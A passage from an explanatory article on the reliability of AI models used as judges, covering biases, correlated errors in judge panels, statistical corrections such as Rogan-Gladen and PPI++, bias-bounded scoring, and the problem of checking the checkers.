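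More accurate judges were usually less biased, though none was free of bias. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7%. Padding affected the smallest Qwen3 in 54.7% of cases, compared with about 13% for MiniMax.

Replacing the judge also breaks comparisons with earlier results, as updates to the essay-grading models did. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four recent judges assessed the same 300 conversations, and each pair of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of them.

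### Why more judges add so little

A developer can let several judges vote instead of choosing one. Yang and colleagues first tried repeated votes from the same judge. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Voting helps most when judges make mistakes on different questions. Let p be the chance that one vote is right, and ρ the correlation between the votes' errors. Yang and colleagues use the beta-binomial model, which allows some questions to attract mostly right votes and others mostly wrong ones. For three votes, it gives:

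- chance that a second vote is right if the first is: m = p + ρ × (1 − p)
- chance that a third vote is right if the first two are: t = (m + ρ) / (1 + ρ)
- chance that the majority is right: p × m × t + 3 × p × m × (1 − t)

The last line adds the chance that all three votes are right to the chance that exactly two are. Suppose each vote is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.70, close to what Yang and colleagues found for MiniMax. Then m is 0.91 and t is about 0.95. All three votes are right 60.3% of the time and exactly two are right 10.1% of the time, so the majority is right 70.4% of the time.

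| Votes | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, correlation of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

Five votes cost five times as much as one and add less than a point. Predictions that allowed for correlated errors typically differed from the observed results by less than one point, while those that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 to 9 points.

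Judges from different companies make more varied mistakes, but still share many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula used earlier for groups of connected raters gives:

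independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if its members' errors had been independent. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel. But a developer needs human labels to know which judge is best. The average judge in the first task was right about 67.5% of the time, so a panel offers some protection against picking a poor judge.

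Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes barely helped, and at the same correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 2.6 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) confirmed that the gains from adding judges shrink quickly. By Kohli's measure, its 32 judges were worth about two independent votes.

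Li and colleagues found that the choice of members matters. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, removed one or two whose errors overlapped with the others', and added weaker judges whose errors overlapped less. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The gain is small, but it shows that simply picking the most accurate judges isn't the best way to build a panel.

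Judges on a panel can also appear to agree more than they do. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges ranked 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less about individual answers (0.72). Much of the agreement came from using the same rubric structure. For training, agreement on individual answers matters more, because each verdict becomes a separate reward.

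Some researchers use a panel's consensus to correct its members. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small network to adjust ten judges' scores toward the group's average, without any human labels. The judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, and they overrated their own answers much less. This works when judges have different biases that partly cancel out, such as each favoring its own answers. If most of them prefer long answers, the adjustment would push the others' scores the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

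Letting judges debate is no clear improvement either. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a small Qwen3 model reached 89.7% on LLMBar after debating GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The researchers didn't record how often their software failed to read a verdict and filled one in, so they don't attribute the small model's gain to the debate.

### When judges approve almost everything

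A majority vote can't correct a bias that most of the judges share. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a strong example in *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labeling the feedback from six of the models.

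Most judges accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This was hard to see from overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

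Jain and colleagues used a "minority veto", under which four votes out of 14 were enough to reject an item. This rule estimated each model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 percentage points. A simple majority was off by up to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing verdicts.

The individual verdicts were still poor. The veto rejected only 30.9% of invalid feedback and 4.5% of valid feedback. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the two errors nearly cancel out, and the panel approves 93.5%. In a class where half of the feedback was invalid, the same panel would approve 82%.

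### Correcting the total with a human-checked sample

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, simple algebra can correct the total. Call the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of wrong outputs that it rejects its true negative rate (TNR). The judge approves some correct outputs and some wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

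Collecting the terms with the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

Subtracting (1 − TNR) from both sides and dividing gives:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Take a judge that accepts 96% of correct outputs and rejects 25% of wrong ones, much like those in Singapore. If 60% of a model's outputs are correct, the judge approves 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75, or 87.6%. The formula recovers the truth:

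(0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 60%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for AI judges. The developer estimates the two rates from a sample of outputs that people have checked.

The weak point is the division by 0.21, which makes any error in the observed rate almost five times as large. Errors in the TPR and TNR matter as well. The table shows what happens if the developer measures the TNR five points too low or too high, when the true rate is 60% and the TPR is 96%:

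| Judge's actual TNR | Corrected rate, TNR measured too low | TNR measured correctly | TNR measured too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47.5% | 60% | 67.7% |
| 90% | 57.5% | 60% | 62.2% |

An error of this size is easy to make, because a TNR of 25% has a typical sampling error of about 4 points even when it is measured on 100 wrong outputs. If only 7.5% of outputs are wrong, as in Singapore, people would have to check about 1,300 outputs to find 100 wrong ones. The correction is therefore least reliable for judges whose results need the most correcting.

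The formula works better with an accurate judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the formula divides by 0.84 and adds little error. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs consisted of comments from two human reviewers. The checked sample had included no such pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the rates were the same for them.

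That assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions from a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
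| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at spotting errors in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. Applying the same error rates to correct both models' results made the estimate less accurate than no correction, and its uncertainty interval excluded the true value. Using separate rates for each model avoided the false conclusion but made the estimate too uncertain to be useful.

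PPI++, the only method that got the direction clearly right, starts from the human-checked sample and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (judge's approval rate on all other outputs − its approval rate on the sample)

Suppose people find 60% of the sample correct, and the judge approves 90% of the sample and 88% of the rest. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 60% + 0.2 × (88% − 90%), or 59.6%. For a poor judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. This makes PPI++ safer, but it still exaggerated Gemma's lead, and it needs a new human-checked sample for every model. Kohli also cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

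Jain and colleagues estimated all the unknown rates together from every judge's verdicts on every model. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With five labeled sets, it averaged 1.2 points, but each test then had only one labeled set left, so this figure is not directly comparable with the minority veto's 2.8 points, which was the largest of six errors. The method also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model, which was not true in Fiedler's biology results.

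All these corrections apply to totals. The severity correction for examiners can adjust each candidate's score, but knowing that a judge approved too many outputs doesn't identify which ones it should have rejected. If a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the wrongly approved outputs still earn rewards.

### A guarantee against specified biases

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a way to limit the effect of a bias on every score without any human labels:

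1. A judge scores a set of answers.
2. The developer makes changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measures how far the scores move.
3. Software pulls all the scores toward a central value, which makes these movements smaller.
4. The software adds a limited amount of random noise.

If the movements are then small enough, the method guarantees:

probability that such a change moves the scores by more than τ ≤ δ

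The developer chooses τ (tau), the largest acceptable movement, and δ, the acceptable risk of exceeding it. With τ at 0.5 points and δ at 1%, the typical movement after the third step must be below 0.5 × √(0.01 / 2), or about 0.035 points.

Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges on 500 difficult user questions. The adjusted scores had correlations of 0.61 to 0.99 with the original rankings. These correlations show how much of the original rankings survived the adjustment, but since those rankings contained the biases, they don't show whether the new rankings are more accurate.

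The guarantee is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers one judge, one set of answers and the kinds of change that the developer tested, plus any others with no larger effect. It doesn't mean that the scores are correct, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would also satisfy it.

The method also doesn't protect rankings. Suppose reformatting raises an answer from 6 to 8, past a rival with 7. If the software divides each score's distance from 5 by ten, the answer moves from 5.1 to 5.3 and still overtakes the rival, now at 5.2, so a preference label based on these scores would still flip. The noise doesn't help either, because the theorem only sets a maximum for it, and the guarantee holds with almost none. The method is useful for showing how much of a score difference could be due to formatting, but it doesn't remove the bias from training labels.

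### Who checks the auditor?

Most of these remedies need some correct answers to begin with. Wang and colleagues chose their auditors with an answer key, Jain and colleagues set the veto threshold with human labels, and the correction formula needs a checked sample. If those answers come from another AI model, somebody has to check that model too, and the results for six-model chains give little reason to expect more layers to solve the problem.

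When people supply the answers, they may disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label and then treat any departure from it as the judge's error. The paper instead groups items by how much people agreed on them, and compares the judge with a person whose ratings it left out. If that person matches the others on only 65% of the disputed items, a judge that also matches them on 65% is doing as well as a person would. This is a fairer standard, but a judge could meet it by sharing the raters' biases.

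Software can check some outcomes without a judge, by comparing a math answer with a known solution or running a program to see whether it works. If the solution or test is right, this ends the regress for the property being measured. These checks also give auditors an easy way to identify bad judges, as the biology questions did.

But developers use AI judges mainly where no such test exists. In the Singapore study, software could run a student's corrected program but couldn't check whether the feedback explained the mistake. Results on checkable questions may not carry over to such tasks. GLM-5 was the best auditor for sycophancy on factual questions, while GPT-4o was the best when the models compared answers by preference. A developer who had used an answer key to choose between them would have picked the wrong one for preference labels.
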